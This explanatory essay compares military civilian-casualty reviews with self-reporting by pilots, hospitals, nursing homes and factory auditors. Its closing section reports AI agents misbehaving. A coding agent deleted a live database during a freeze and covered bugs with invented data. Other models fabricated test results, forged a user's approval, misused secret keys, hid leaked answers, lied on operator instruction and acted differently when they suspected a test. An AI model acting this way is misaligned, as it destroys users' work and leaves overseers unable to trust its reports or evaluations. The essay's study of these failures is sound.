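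The Times compared the Pentagon's explanations with what its reporters found on the ground. In the military's records, mistaking civilians for fighters played a part in 4% of accepted cases. At the sites reporters visited, it was a major factor in 17% of incidents and accounted for nearly a third of the deaths and injuries. The reporters did not choose their sites at random, so the size of the difference is uncertain. If reviewers trusted the targeting file, one would expect the military's figure to be lower, because a reviewer who accepts that the dead were fighters has no mistake to record. Urban acknowledged that confirmation bias, the tendency to read new evidence as support for existing beliefs, was "a real concern".

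In many cases, the command that had approved a strike also reviewed it. One special operations unit used a single paragraph to reject a report of up to nine deaths near Raqqa, saying it had looked at its strikes in the area and found no evidence of civilian casualties.

The military undercounted civilian casualties even among the cases it accepted. About 37% of these cases had started with journalists or nongovernmental organisations investigating on the ground, and in those the official death toll roughly matched the outside investigators' count. In the rest, the Times found nearly twice as many civilian casualties as the military had acknowledged. After a strike on the Syrian hamlet of Tokhar in July 2016, the military estimated that between 7 and 24 civilians might have died among ISIS fighters. Khan visited two years later and documented more than 120 dead villagers.

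Such undercounting explains only part of the gap between official and independent totals. Even doubling the coalition's whole count would bring it to just over a third of Airwars' low estimate, so most of the missing deaths must be in cases that the military rejected or never opened.

### Investigation, publication and payment

A commander who wants to know why civilians died can order a fuller investigation. In the Times files, reviewers recommended one in fewer than 12% of accepted cases. The military introduced the quick review in about 2014 to handle large numbers of reports. According to McNerney and colleagues, it tended to replace the investigations it was meant to supplement. Commanders in Afghanistan had generally required an investigation after every incident, and reviews of the combined findings between 2009 and 2012 helped them reduce civilian deaths. In Iraq and Syria, commanders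 mostly relied on the quick review, which might establish that a strike had killed civilians but seldom established why.

Before the Times published the files, the military had released fewer than 20 of the assessments. Its monthly summaries typically gave each allegation one sentence, with a date, a rough location and a verdict. Readers could not learn from them that a rejection rested on 82 seconds of video, or that the officer had searched near the wrong cemetery, a mistake a family could have pointed out.

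The Pentagon can offer money to victims or their families as a gesture of sympathy, without admitting fault. Such payments were rarer still, and the Times files record fewer than a dozen. The Pentagon made none in 2020 and one in 2021, according to The Nation (2024). For the three Yemen strikes, the Department of War decided that payment was "not appropriate" and gave no reason. Paying families would also make the count of the dead more accurate, because someone would have to find the survivors and could ask them who else had died.

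The Pentagon added the 2018 deaths in its latest report after more thorough reviews. The review of an operation in Al Baghdadi, Iraq, included site visits and witness interviews. In the Somali case, which concerned the death of a teenage boy, civil society groups supplied new information, and reviewers re-examined old footage with new methods. Each correction took more than seven years.

### Baghuz

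The military looked and missed the harm in Zerai, but it cannot claim to have missed it in Baghuz, the last Syrian village that ISIS held. On March 18, 2019, an American jet dropped a 500-pound bomb on a crowd near the village while a drone filmed in high definition. A jet then dropped two 2,000-pound bombs on survivors. The military first estimated that about 70 people had died, most of them women and children, and later put the toll at 80.

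People inside the military noticed the harm at once, and there was video of it. An Air Force lawyer reported the strike as a possible war crime, which should have led to a formal investigation, but none followed. Coalition forces bulldozed the site. The public learned of the deaths when the New York Times reported them in November 2021. People who had worked with Talon Anvil, the secret unit that ordered the strike, told the Times that it often sidestepped rules meant to protect civilians. Cases with missing documents and omissions in the files were also often Talon Anvil's.

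Central Command then said that the strike had killed 80 people, including 16 fighters and four civilians. It could not say whether the other 60 were fighters or civilians, because women and children in ISIS sometimes carried weapons. The defense secretary, Lloyd Austin, ordered a new review from General Michael Garrett, who led the Army's largest command and had played no part in the strike. In May 2022, the Pentagon announced his findings. He concluded that the strike had killed 52 fighters and four civilians, wounded 15 other civilians, and not broken the laws of war. Several headquarters had reported the case late or failed to follow the rules for reviewing it, but Garrett found no intent to conceal anything, and the Pentagon punished nobody.

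Gene Tate, who had worked on the case for the Pentagon's inspector general, had already told the Times that senior officials seemed determined to bury it. Critics of Garrett's review objected that the Pentagon released only a summary, and that once again nobody would answer for the deaths or the delay. Outsiders cannot tell from the summary how a first estimate of about 70 dead, most of them women and children, became four civilian deaths. The civilian count depends largely on whom the reviewers considered fighters, which outsiders cannot check without the video and the evidence about each person.

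Garrett may have been right that no one set out to hide the strike. But the military's own staff had estimated dozens of deaths, and the public count included none of them for more than two years. Better cameras would not have corrected the count, because the staff already had that estimate.

### Which losses need no dishonesty

Most of these losses could happen even if all of a military's staff were honest. An analyst who cannot see into a basement will report that it was empty, an officer who searches an incomplete log will report that there was no strike, and a reviewer who trusts the intelligence behind a strike will count the dead as fighters. Failed matches and missing details, neither of which requires deception, alone account for at least three-quarters of the rejections in the Times files.

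The inflated standard of proof is harder to classify. A reviewer can apply it in good faith, believing that a video showing no civilian harm is proof that none occurred. But the military has been warned repeatedly about its methods. A 2010 study found that its data were not good enough to learn from, and McNerney and colleagues reached the same conclusion a decade later. An institution that keeps a procedure after learning that it undercounts harm is choosing not to find out the full extent of that harm, even if it may not be lying.

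Only reluctance to disclose requires someone to know about harm and keep quiet, and secrecy rules or fear of blame may explain that silence without any plan to deceive. There is also some evidence of deliberate concealment. An analyst who recorded strike footage told the Times anonymously that superiors would have the cameras "look somewhere else" when they knew they had hit a bad target. After a 2015 bombing in Hawija, Iraq, that killed as many as 70 civilians, the Dutch defence minister worked to suppress the findings of the military's investigation. Lewis said almost all of his analysis of the civilian casualty files was cut from the Joint Staff's 2018 study.

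Deliberate concealment can also lead to honest mistakes. If an officer turns the camera away, the reviewer who opens the file months later will find no sign of civilian deaths and may reject the report in good faith. Questioning the reviewer would not reveal the concealment. We therefore cannot determine from the files what share of the lost cases began with a lie.

### The 2022 plan and its reversal

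Austin ordered an overhaul in January 2022, weeks after the Times published the files, and released a plan that August. It listed 133 actions under 11 objectives for the department to complete by September 2025. Several addressed the faults described above. A single database would replace scattered records of strikes and harm. Commands would adopt standard procedures for assessing reports, and independent "red teams" would challenge the assumptions behind a target before a strike. A new Civilian Protection Center of Excellence would train staff and collect lessons.

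The Department of Defense Inspector General examined the results in a report dated May 13, 2026. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed the other four, and the database was on schedule to open that October. Central Command had also held its first interview under the new programme with someone American forces had harmed. But offices had struggled to hire qualified staff, and the committee in charge did not settle who was responsible for each action until December 2024.

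The committee also tracked progress largely through self-reports, which offices entered in a software tool. An official in the Pentagon's policy office called the data incomplete and inaccurate. The Joint Staff replied that it had required documents as proof of completion. The inspectors could not access the tool to check, and concluded that the committee should have verified the work itself.

In February 2025, the acting head of policy and the secretary of the Army proposed shrinking or abolishing the protection centre. The Army also proposed scrapping the whole plan. Pete Hegseth, the defense secretary, had announced no decision by April 2026, but the department had acted as though he had. The Army stopped funding the database, the committee stopped meeting, and many of the specialists left or moved to other jobs. The department did not fully meet any objective by the deadline. The Joint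 Staff disputes this, saying one was complete by December 2024.

The protection centre had about 40 staff in January 2025 and nine by the end of September, according to the Department of War's *Annual Report on the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026). The report calls this a cut of about two-thirds, but by its own figures the cut was more than three-quarters. During the bombing of Yemen in spring 2025, the centre advised Central Command on how far to trust local organisations that reported civilian harm. It also planned to send staff to help with the assessments, but the campaign ended first.

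The centre built a prototype AI assistant. The Department of War describes it as a tool that helps staff analyse data on the civilian environment, meaning the civilian population and surroundings that troops must take into account. In one exercise, it cut the time staff needed to validate such information by 97%. The description doesn't mention the assistant being used to judge reports of casualties, although the headline of Turse (2026), *Hegseth's War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, could leave the impression that software now decides whether a strike killed civilians. But a separate study that the centre commissioned recommended using AI to analyse data for civilian harm assessments in large wars.

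Federal law still requires the Pentagon to run the centre and to have a policy on civilian casualties. The inspector general asked for a plan to ensure compliance, but the under secretary for policy did not agree that the department needed one. In August, Rose and Allam (2026) reported in *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* that senior officers had advised Hegseth to keep the programme. They added that criticism over civilian deaths since the cuts might lead the Pentagon to restore part of the programme.

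## When institutions report their own failures accurately

Self-reporting is hard for armed forces because the people responsible often cannot visit the places where the harm happens. Pilots, hospitals, nursing homes and factories also report their own failures, usually in easier conditions. In several of these fields, checks against independent evidence found some reporting rates as low as the military's and others much higher. The differences suggest what accurate self-reporting requires.

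### When it pays to admit harm

Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, worked out when a person who has caused harm, and who cares only about the consequences for themselves, will report it. In their model, an authority examines a fraction p of the people who report nothing, and anyone it catches pays a penalty s. A person who comes forward pays a smaller penalty r and faces no examination. Silence therefore costs p × s on average, and a rational wrongdoer reports only if:

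r ≤ p × s

Suppose the chance of detection is 5% and the penalty for those caught is 100. The expected penalty for staying silent is then 5, so anyone who reports will do so only if the reporting penalty, r, is 5 or less. In practice, r has to include all the harm that follows from an admission, such as legal fees, lost customers and embarrassment, as well as any fine.

Leniency fails if nobody checks. When the chance of detection is zero, silence carries no penalty, so it remains the better choice even if the penalty for reporting is cut from 50 to 1. Detection without leniency also fails. If the penalty is 100 whether people confess or get caught, silence is still better when the authority catches 90% of offenders, because the expected penalty is 90. Offenders also have a reason to hide evidence, which the model leaves out. Deleting a record that cuts the chance of detection from 90% to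 40% lowers the expected penalty by 50.

In the model, leniency for those who confess doesn't encourage harm. Anyone considering a harmful act expects to lose 5 whether they plan to confess or keep quiet, so the same people commit it as would without leniency. Leniency also leaves the authority with fewer people to examine. If 200 of 1,000 firms break a rule and none report it, the authority has to examine 50 firms to maintain a 5% chance of detection. If all 200 report it, the authority only has to examine 5% of the other 800, which is 40.

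Kaplow and Shavell also found that the authority should examine people who report nothing more often than people who admit something. Suppose the penalty is 2 for admitting a minor harm and 5 for admitting a serious one, and the maximum penalty is 100. The cheapest scheme that keeps everyone truthful examines 5% of those who report nothing, about 3% of those who admit a minor harm, and nobody who admits a serious one. The 3% rate removes the gain from reporting a serious harm as a minor one, because people who did so would pay 2 at once and face a 3% risk of paying another 98. That averages about 5, the same as the penalty for admitting the serious harm.

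The quality of the examination matters as much as its frequency. If examiners miss half of the guilty people they examine, the threshold in the first example drops from 5 to 2.5. If a military reviewed every strike by aerial video but missed harm in 19 of 21 cases, as in Afghanistan, the threshold would still be below 10 out of 100.

Real people stay silent more often than the model predicts, and Kaplow and Shavell suggest three reasons. The discount for reporting may be too small, which they thought was common. People may underestimate their risk of being caught or not know they have done anything reportable, like a firm that doesn't realise a chemical it uses is regulated. And some people know they are unusually hard to catch. With a reporting penalty of 5, a firm with a 10% chance of being caught will report, but a firm with a 1% chance will not. Self-reports will therefore tend to over-represent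 harms that investigators would probably have found anyway.

### Pilots who report to NASA

The Aviation Safety Reporting System lets American pilots report their mistakes with less risk of punishment. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which licenses pilots and can fine or suspend them, started its own reporting programme in 1975. Pilots were wary of confessing to the body that could punish them, so the FAA brought in NASA, which has run the system since 1976 with FAA funding. NASA cannot punish pilots, and it removes names and other identifying details before it shares what it has learned.

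A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude and reports it within ten days can generally avoid a fine or suspension if the FAA learns of the violation from another source. This protection does not cover deliberate violations, crimes or accidents, or pilots the FAA has found in violation during the previous five years. The FAA can still record the violation.

In Kaplow and Shavell's terms, the penalty for reporting (r) is close to zero, and the probability of detection (p) is above zero because a controller may have seen the deviation on radar. Pilots who think someone noticed therefore have a selfish reason to report, but those who are sure that nobody did gain nothing from the immunity and will report only out of concern for safety.

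The number of reports pilots send to NASA doesn't measure how many mistakes they make. Reporting is voluntary for most events, some pilots report more readily than others, and NASA does not verify most of what they write. If reports of altitude errors doubled in a year, pilots might be making more errors, but they might also be more aware of the immunity offered for reporting, or more worried about being caught because radar had improved. At best, the reports give a minimum number of errors. The reporting rate is unknown because the only witnesses to many errors were in the cockpit.

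The reports are valuable for learning how things go wrong, but NASA gets them by giving up much of what accountability requires, because nobody can use an anonymous report to decide who should answer for a mistake. The FAA can still hold people responsible, but only by relying on other evidence and by excluding crimes and accidents from the scheme.

### Hospital reports against patients' charts

Hospitals that treat patients under Medicare, the US government's insurance for older and disabled people, must track the harm that their care causes. The inspector general of the US health department (HHS OIG) has twice measured how much of this harm they record. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012) began with a random sample of 780 patients discharged from hospitals in October 2008. Nurses and medical coders screened the patients' records for signs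 of harm, and doctors reviewed the records that had them and identified 302 cases. The reviewers then asked the hospitals whether their incident reporting systems had recorded those cases.

Hospitals responded about 293 of the cases and had captured 40 of them, or 14%, although all 189 of these hospitals had an incident reporting system.

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* summarises a second review, of patients discharged ten years after those in the first. Hospitals confirmed capturing only 35% of the harm events, less than the half that the title suggests. According to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the reviewers could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%.

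| | 2012 review | 2025 review |
|---|---|---|
| Patients discharged in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Patients sampled | 780 | 770 |
| Cases of harm that hospitals answered for | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | Incident reporting systems | Incident reporting and other surveillance systems |
| Captured | 40 (14%) | 94 (35%) |
| Not captured | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | None | 16% |

The inspector general sees the change as a sign of improvement, but the second review counted more ways of capturing a case. Fierce Healthcare reports that the 94 captured cases came most often from reviews of medical records (54%) or real-time monitoring of patients (40%). If incident reports were less common than either, they caught at most 37 of the 266 cases, or 14%. That is no more than incident systems caught ten years earlier. The comparison is rough because the 2012 figure included some specialised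 systems, such as infection logs, but most or all of the progress may have come from methods that do not depend on staff deciding to report.

#### Why staff did not report

Dishonesty explains little of the shortfall in 2012. Hospital administrators said that staff probably hadn't considered 62% of all the cases reportable. Often there was no obvious error, the harm was a known side effect, or it was so common that staff no longer remarked on it. Another 25% of cases were of kinds that staff usually reported but had missed this time. Administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would report them. If staff had reported all of these, the reporting rate would have risen only to 38%.

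Staff reported every patient fall in the sample, but only one of 17 cases of harm from catheters. A fall happens at a particular moment and hospitals train staff to report it, whereas a catheter infection develops over days and staff may regard it as an ordinary part of a hospital stay. The same kinds of staff used the same reporting systems in both cases, so the difference is probably due to how easy the harm was to notice and whether staff had learned to think of it as harm.

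The later review found much the same. Staff had not considered 46% of the missed cases to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying illness, according to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*. Hospitals said only 8% of the missed cases were ones their systems should have caught.

Hospitals fail to capture serious harm as well as trivial cases, so the inspector general's broad definition of harm does not fully explain what they leave out. In 2012 they had captured two of the 18 cases that ended in permanent disability or death. The 2025 review again found that they were no more likely to capture severe harm than temporary harm. The definition may explain some of the omissions, because it covers harm "regardless of preventability, severity or cause", as BenefitsPRO (2025) quotes it. Reviewers judged that better care would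 have prevented only 43% of the cases from 2018, and a doctor who gives the right drug and sees a known side effect may reasonably not think of it as a failure.

A better objection is that the exact percentages could be somewhat too low. Hospitals answered the first survey two years after the events and the second about five years after, and some may have lost records or withheld them for fear of lawsuits.

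#### From the hospital to the regulator

A captured case may still never reach a regulator. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) found that federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured cases to an outside body, but hospitals had reported five. They had reported one of the eight cases that states required, and two of the seven unreported cases contributed to a patient's death. Hospitals also volunteered seven cases that no rule required. In total, they reported 12 of 266 cases, or less than 5%, not counting confidential reports to patient safety organisations.

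These numbers are small, but they qualify an earlier, more reassuring explanation. After a similar finding in 2012, the inspector general concluded that hospitals reported little harm to states mainly because they had failed to identify it, as *Few adverse events reported to state systems* describes. In the later sample, hospitals had identified all 15 reportable cases but did not report ten of them. Some of these omissions came from confusion. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff thought the patient had arrived with it, but the reviewing doctors found that it had developed more than three days after admission.

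A hospital that misses most of its cases of harm is also unlikely to be told that it does. In 2012 the private organisations that accredit hospitals told the inspector general that they looked at how a hospital used its incident reports, but would examine how it collected them only if some other problem came up. The 2025 review recommended that Medicare's inspectors prioritise the rule requiring hospitals to track harm. Officials closed that recommendation in November 2025 without carrying it out.

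### Falls in nursing homes

Hospital staff reported all the falls in the 2012 sample to systems inside their own hospitals. Nursing homes report falls to the government, which publishes a fall rate for each home to help families choose one. HHS OIG's *Nursing Homes Failed To Report 43 Percent of Falls With Major Injury* (2025) compared those reports with Medicare's hospital bills. From July 2022 to June 2023, the bills showed 42,236 falls in which a resident broke a bone or suffered another major injury and went to hospital. The homes left 18,369 of these falls out of their assessments.

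A reporting rate of 57% is four times the rate at which hospitals reported harm of all kinds in 2012, perhaps because a broken hip is hard to overlook. But the missing falls made the published rates misleading for families choosing a home. Homes with the lowest published rates had left out almost two-thirds of the falls that the reviewers found, compared with about a third at homes with the highest. One New York home reported three of its 13 serious falls. Its published rate was 1.3%, against a national average of 3.4%, and it had the top rating of five stars.

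The inspector general did not investigate why homes omitted falls. For-profit homes omitted more (45%) than government-owned ones (33%), which fits the explanation that homes hide falls to protect their ratings. But omitting falls lowers a home's published rate whether it is deliberate or careless. Only falls among long-stay residents count towards the star rating, and homes omitted 27% of those, compared with 54% of falls among short-stay residents. If ratings were the main motive, one would expect the opposite. Staff may also not learn how serious an injury was until the hospital diagnoses it, although the rules require them to correct the assessment when they do.

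The government already had the hospital bills that exposed the omissions, but it calculated the published rates from the homes' reports alone. It has since begun auditing some homes' records, and it plans to calculate fall rates from both hospital bills and homes' reports.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on how to make reports more accurate comes from a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required many factories to have a private auditor measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, so an auditor who reported too many violations risked losing customers. The factories had a good deal of control over these audits, though the audits were not strictly self-reports.

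Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested whether changing that arrangement would affect the readings. They worked with the state's regulator on 473 factories for two years and left about half under the old system. For the rest, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Independent engineers then repeated the measurements at a random sample of factories. In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

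Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust and soot in smoke, but the engineers found that 59% did. Many of the auditors' false readings were just below the limit. Under the new system, auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied. The factories also cut their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favourable reading.

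Because factories were assigned at random, the new rules very likely caused the change. The experiment cannot show which rule mattered most, since every factory in the treatment group got all of them. An auditor with a guaranteed fee might still have invented readings to avoid a visit if nobody repeated the measurements, and repeating them might have achieved less if factories could still choose their own auditors.

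### Four conditions

These cases support four conditions for accurate self-reporting, although only the Gujarat experiment tested any of them directly.

The reporter has to be able to notice the harm and recognise it as harm. Hospital staff reported falls but overlooked infections. Immunity from punishment would not have helped them report something they did not think was wrong.

Institutions report their own failures accurately only if admitting a failure does them much less harm than getting caught. Pilots, for example, get protection from punishment in exchange for reporting. Evidence from nursing homes supports this less strongly, because homes left out falls that had no effect on their star ratings even more often than falls that did.

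Accurate self-reporting also requires that someone is likely to find omissions and that finding them has consequences. In Gujarat, auditors knew that engineers might repeat any of their measurements. Hospitals and nursing homes could omit harm from their reports for years before an inspector general compared the reports with other records, and even then the inspector general usually only made a recommendation to regulators.

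Finally, the person who checks must not get work or pay from the person being checked. Gujarat's old system required yearly visits by professional auditors, but it still missed most violations.

The coalition's reviews of its air strikes in Iraq and Syria lacked three of these conditions. Reviewers could not see inside buildings, commands often judged their own strikes, and when outsiders exposed omissions, the coalition rarely did more than correct a figure.

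The remaining condition, that admitting harm carries little penalty, is harder to assess. Admitting a death had few formal consequences for the military, which seldom paid families or disciplined staff, but it could still damage careers and public support for the war. Leaving out a death also carried almost no formal penalty. Under Kaplow and Shavell's rule, even minor political damage would then have been enough to discourage an admission, however likely outsiders were to discover the death.

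## What AI agents get wrong about their own actions

AI agents can misreport their work even though, unlike armies, they have no careers or public support to protect. In July 2025, a coding agent did so in several different ways within about a week.

Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, a community for people who run software companies, was building an app by giving plain-English instructions to Replit's AI agent and posting about the project on X as he went. By his account, the agent covered up bugs with invented data and misreported test results. Then, during a freeze in which it was supposed to change nothing without his permission, it ran a command that wiped the app's live database, which held records on more than 1,200 executives and a similar number of companies.

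When Lemkin asked what had happened, the agent replied that it had deleted the data and ignored the freeze. It said it had seen empty query results and "panicked". It also said that a rollback could not restore the database, but Lemkin tried one and it worked. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, called the deletion unacceptable. He said the company was separating test databases from live ones and building a mode in which the agent could plan changes without making them.

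The agent's account contained a true admission, a reason that nobody could check, and a false statement about the damage. The false statement could have done the most harm, because Lemkin would have lost his data if he had believed it. It also made the agent's mistake look worse, so the agent was probably not trying to hide the damage. More likely, it did not know what Replit's rollback covered and answered anyway. The invented data is harder to excuse, because the agent had produced it. Most of what the public knows comes from Lemkin's posts and screenshots, so outsiders cannot check what information the agent had when it made each statement.

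### Ignorance, confabulation and lies

An agent may give a false account because it never had the right information. It may also confabulate, producing a plausible account without the knowledge to support it. Or it may lie, contradicting what it internally represents as true. All three can produce the same sentence, so investigators need other evidence to tell them apart.

Checking an agent's report naturally starts with the record of the run. If the agent was shown a failed test result but reported a pass, it either overlooked the result or misreported it. If nothing in the run was relevant to the claim, the agent was at best guessing.

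Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, a model released in September 2026, describes a case of the second kind. (A system card is a developer's report on how it tested a new model.) In a chat where it could not run code, the model wrote two versions of the computer opponent for a browser game. It told the user that in its runs the second version "wins decisively", although it had run neither version.

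The transcript proves that the claim was invented, but not that the model had any internal sign of this. To look for one, Anthropic used a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes in English a model's internal activity at a given word. The descriptions for that passage included the phrase "never actually ran it in the session", which is evidence that the model fabricated the claim knowingly.

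In some other cases that looked similar from the outside, the model took a consequential step that the user had not asked for, but its internal activity represented the user as having approved it. An agent in that state could report the approval sincerely. Anthropic mostly applied the tool to an early version of the model and to transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged, so these cases are weak evidence of how common each kind of error is. The tool's descriptions could also be wrong, since they are generated text. The game case is convincing largely because the transcript independently rules out any runs.

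Researchers can also keep the task the same but change the model's reasons to be accurate. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a test of this kind by Apollo Research, which studies AI deception. In a simulated research task, GPT-6 Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs. Apollo then ran the task 20,000 more times with an explanation of the harm that inaccurate data would cause. At the original rate, about 34 of those runs would have contained false labels, but none did. The explanation would not have helped if the model had been unable to label the data correctly. It might have prevented careless errors as well as deliberate falsification, but when asked follow-up questions, the model sometimes repeated its false claims to a human or did not correct them.

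### How agents fail at each step

Agents can fail to notice harm because they don't check their work. Anthropic reviewed 886 sessions in which its staff had used Claude Mythos 5. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), the model presented guesses as facts and skipped checks that would have taken almost no effort. An agent that reports "the change works" without running the program may have broken it and not know.

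An agent can also lose track of what it did during a long task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the surrounding software often condenses earlier steps into a summary. If the summary doesn't mention that the agent deleted a file, the final report probably won't either.

Agents sometimes corrupt the records that other people rely on. In one case that Anthropic's monitoring caught, a system required a user's explicit approval before a destructive operation. Claude Fable 5.1, which is the same model as Mythos 5.1 with more safeguards, made up a quotation in which the user approved the deletion. An investigator who found the quotation would conclude that the user was responsible. In another case, staff had asked the model to count consecutive alerts that no human had answered. It reset the count to zero, claiming that a person, whose name it had made up, had congratulated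 it. Anthropic found the model circumventing restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored, and erratic behaviour like the false reset in fewer than 0.001%.

Whether an agent considers an action harmful or a breach depends on how it interprets its instructions. OpenAI found that its coding agents often assumed an action was allowed unless someone had clearly prohibited it. In one simulated job, a user asked GPT-6 Astra to investigate duplicate notifications. The model found a service's secret key and used it to read Slack messages without asking. An agent that thinks a debugging request permits this would see no breach to report, much like the hospital staff who did not think of infections as reportable.

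Agents can also judge their own work too generously. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes an example from Anthropic's tests of Mythos 5.2 on biology research, in which the model overestimated the novelty of minor variations on existing work. An agent with this bias will sincerely report mediocre work as a success.

An agent may not tell its user something the user should know, even when it has found and recognised it. Anthropic gave models coding tasks in which the answer was already in the files, for example in a newer version of the software. In 70.1% of cases, Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without telling the user. A user who read the final message would believe the model had solved the problem itself. However, the user hadn't asked where the solution came from, and using the answer did not necessarily harm anyone.

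### How often agents misreport

Developers have measured misreporting in several ways, and the results range from less than one percent to more than two-thirds. Both figures for dishonest summaries in the table below come from Digital Applied (2026), which summarised Anthropic's system card for Fable 5. The other rows come from the two system cards described above.

| What the researchers counted | Newer model | Older model |
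|---|---|---|
| Final report clearly contradicts what the model did, in training tasks | 0.18% (Mythos 5.1) | 0.59% (Opus 4.6) |
| False data labels in a simulated research task | 0.17% (GPT-6 Astra) | 36% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| Dishonest summaries of coding work | 4.6% (Fable 5) | 65.2% (Sonnet 4.6) |
| Leaked answer used without telling the user | 70.1% (Mythos 5.1) | Higher for some models, lower for others |

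The first three rows show large drops in outright false statements. OpenAI found similar drops in dishonesty in two other tests. In coding tasks selected to tempt models into dishonesty, GPT-5.6 Sol made misleading claims about finished work, checks or available tools four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. In the other test, the task called for a web search but the search tool was unavailable, and GPT-5.6 Sol failed to admit this ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

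Models have improved less at avoiding omissions than at avoiding false claims. Anthropic also tests each model in about 4,100 simulated sessions, in which one AI model sets up situations that might lead to bad behaviour and another scores the result. Mythos 5.1 falsely claimed to have completed work less often than earlier models, and it misrepresented files and requests less often. Its scores on other ways of misleading users, including leaving out important facts and not disclosing its own bad or lazy behaviour, were broadly similar to those of other recent models. These omissions matter a lot for accountability because the user may not know there is anything to ask about.

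The 0.18% rate is a share of all training tasks, most of which presumably involved no harm. In the earlier example of 100,000 tasks, of which 2,000 cause harm, it would mean 180 clearly false reports. Depending on how many of those reports concerned harmful tasks, the agents would be giving a false account of between 0% and 9% of the harms. Anthropic designed the classifier to flag only clear-cut contradictions, so it misses subtler ones, and a report that omits the damage may not contradict anything. The share of harms that agents report could therefore be far below 91%.

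A broader definition gives a much higher figure. OpenAI reran 54,218 of its staff's past coding tasks with GPT-6 Astra, using another model to simulate software tools' responses. A monitor flagged 13.62% of the reruns for low-severity misbehaviour, compared with 19.46% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Typical examples were overstating confidence and claiming more success than the work justified. The flags also cover other misbehaviour, so the share that involves misreporting is unknown. More serious flags were rare for both models, at 34 and 73 tasks.

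These figures are also self-reports, by developers with products to sell. Fortune (2026) found from archived copies of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra announcement that, on launch day, the company cut the model's published hallucination rate (how often it states falsehoods as facts) from 4.2% to 2%. The figure for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, went from 12.2% to 9.4%, so Astra's rate fell from about a third of Sol's to about a fifth. OpenAI said it had made fixes so that the numbers were its best estimate of the performance available to users. In June 2026, Anthropic corrected its card for Mythos 5, which had described a grading change that the company had not yet applied to the runs behind its published scores (Anthropic, 2026). The mistake may well have been innocent, but it was similar to an agent reporting unfinished work as done.

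### Honesty under pressure

The MASK benchmark tests whether models contradict their own beliefs when given a reason to. In March 2025, Ren and colleagues found that no model was explicitly honest in more than 46% of cases. The lying rates they listed ranged from 27% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet to 63% for Grok 2. In cases that were neither honest nor lies, the model evaded the question, refused, or had no consistent belief to contradict. An automated grader scored the responses, and its scores matched human judgments in 86% of a sample of 150.

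Newer MASK scores are not directly comparable with the 46%. Anthropic reports how often a model does not contradict its belief, so an evasive answer counts as honest. On that measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have scored about 73% in the original study, even though it was explicitly honest less than half the time.

Mythos 5.1 scored lower on this test than the other Claude models released since Claude Mythos Preview in spring 2026. Anthropic traced the drop to cases in which the operator told the model to make a false claim, such as that the moon landing was faked. The model recognised in its written reasoning that the claim was false but complied, partly because it judged the harm to be low.

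A model that repeats a conspiracy theory on request might still refuse to lie about a deleted database. But the result matters for accountability because operators write these instructions, and an operator may want customers to be told that nothing went wrong. Whether customers hear the truth would then depend on what the model considers low-harm.

Ren and colleagues also found that models which had lied admitted it when asked. Investigators therefore have reason to question an agent again in a neutral setting, without the instructions that shaped its first answer. Apollo's follow-up questions to GPT-6 Astra showed that this does not always work.

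### When a model suspects a test

All these tests assume that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use, which is becoming harder to believe. Apollo found that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning mentioned that it might be being tested in 41% of samples at one high reasoning-effort setting and 51% at the maximum. Apollo had three days to test the model and concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way about the model's honesty.

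Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026 (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). In 43% of the transcripts from its simulated sessions, tools for reading the model's internal activity linked an awareness of being tested to a choice the model made, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) objects that the company gives little indication of whether this awareness improved or worsened the model's behavior, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't adjust the scores for the effect of this awareness.

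One small experiment suggests that the effect can be large. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, the pseudonymous researcher peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs, but in 7% when the instructions began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, which took the shortcut in 57% of runs without it and 53% with it. The work took a few days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative.

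In the same experiments, an automated grader marked some of Fable 5.2's solutions as cheating. After skimming the model's descriptions of those solutions, peralice thought the grader was faulty, but a closer look at the code showed that the grader was right. The numbers in the descriptions were slightly different from those in the code, and the difference changed what the solutions did. A reader who had only the descriptions would have had no reason to investigate.

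### Whether agents know why they acted

An investigator usually wants to know why something happened as well as what happened. An agent will nearly always offer a reason, but the reason can be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. One internal pathway estimated the rough size of the answer, while another worked out the last digit. When asked how it had got 95, the model described the school method of adding the ones, carrying the one and adding the tens. It had learned to explain addition separately from learning to do it, presumably from people's explanations.

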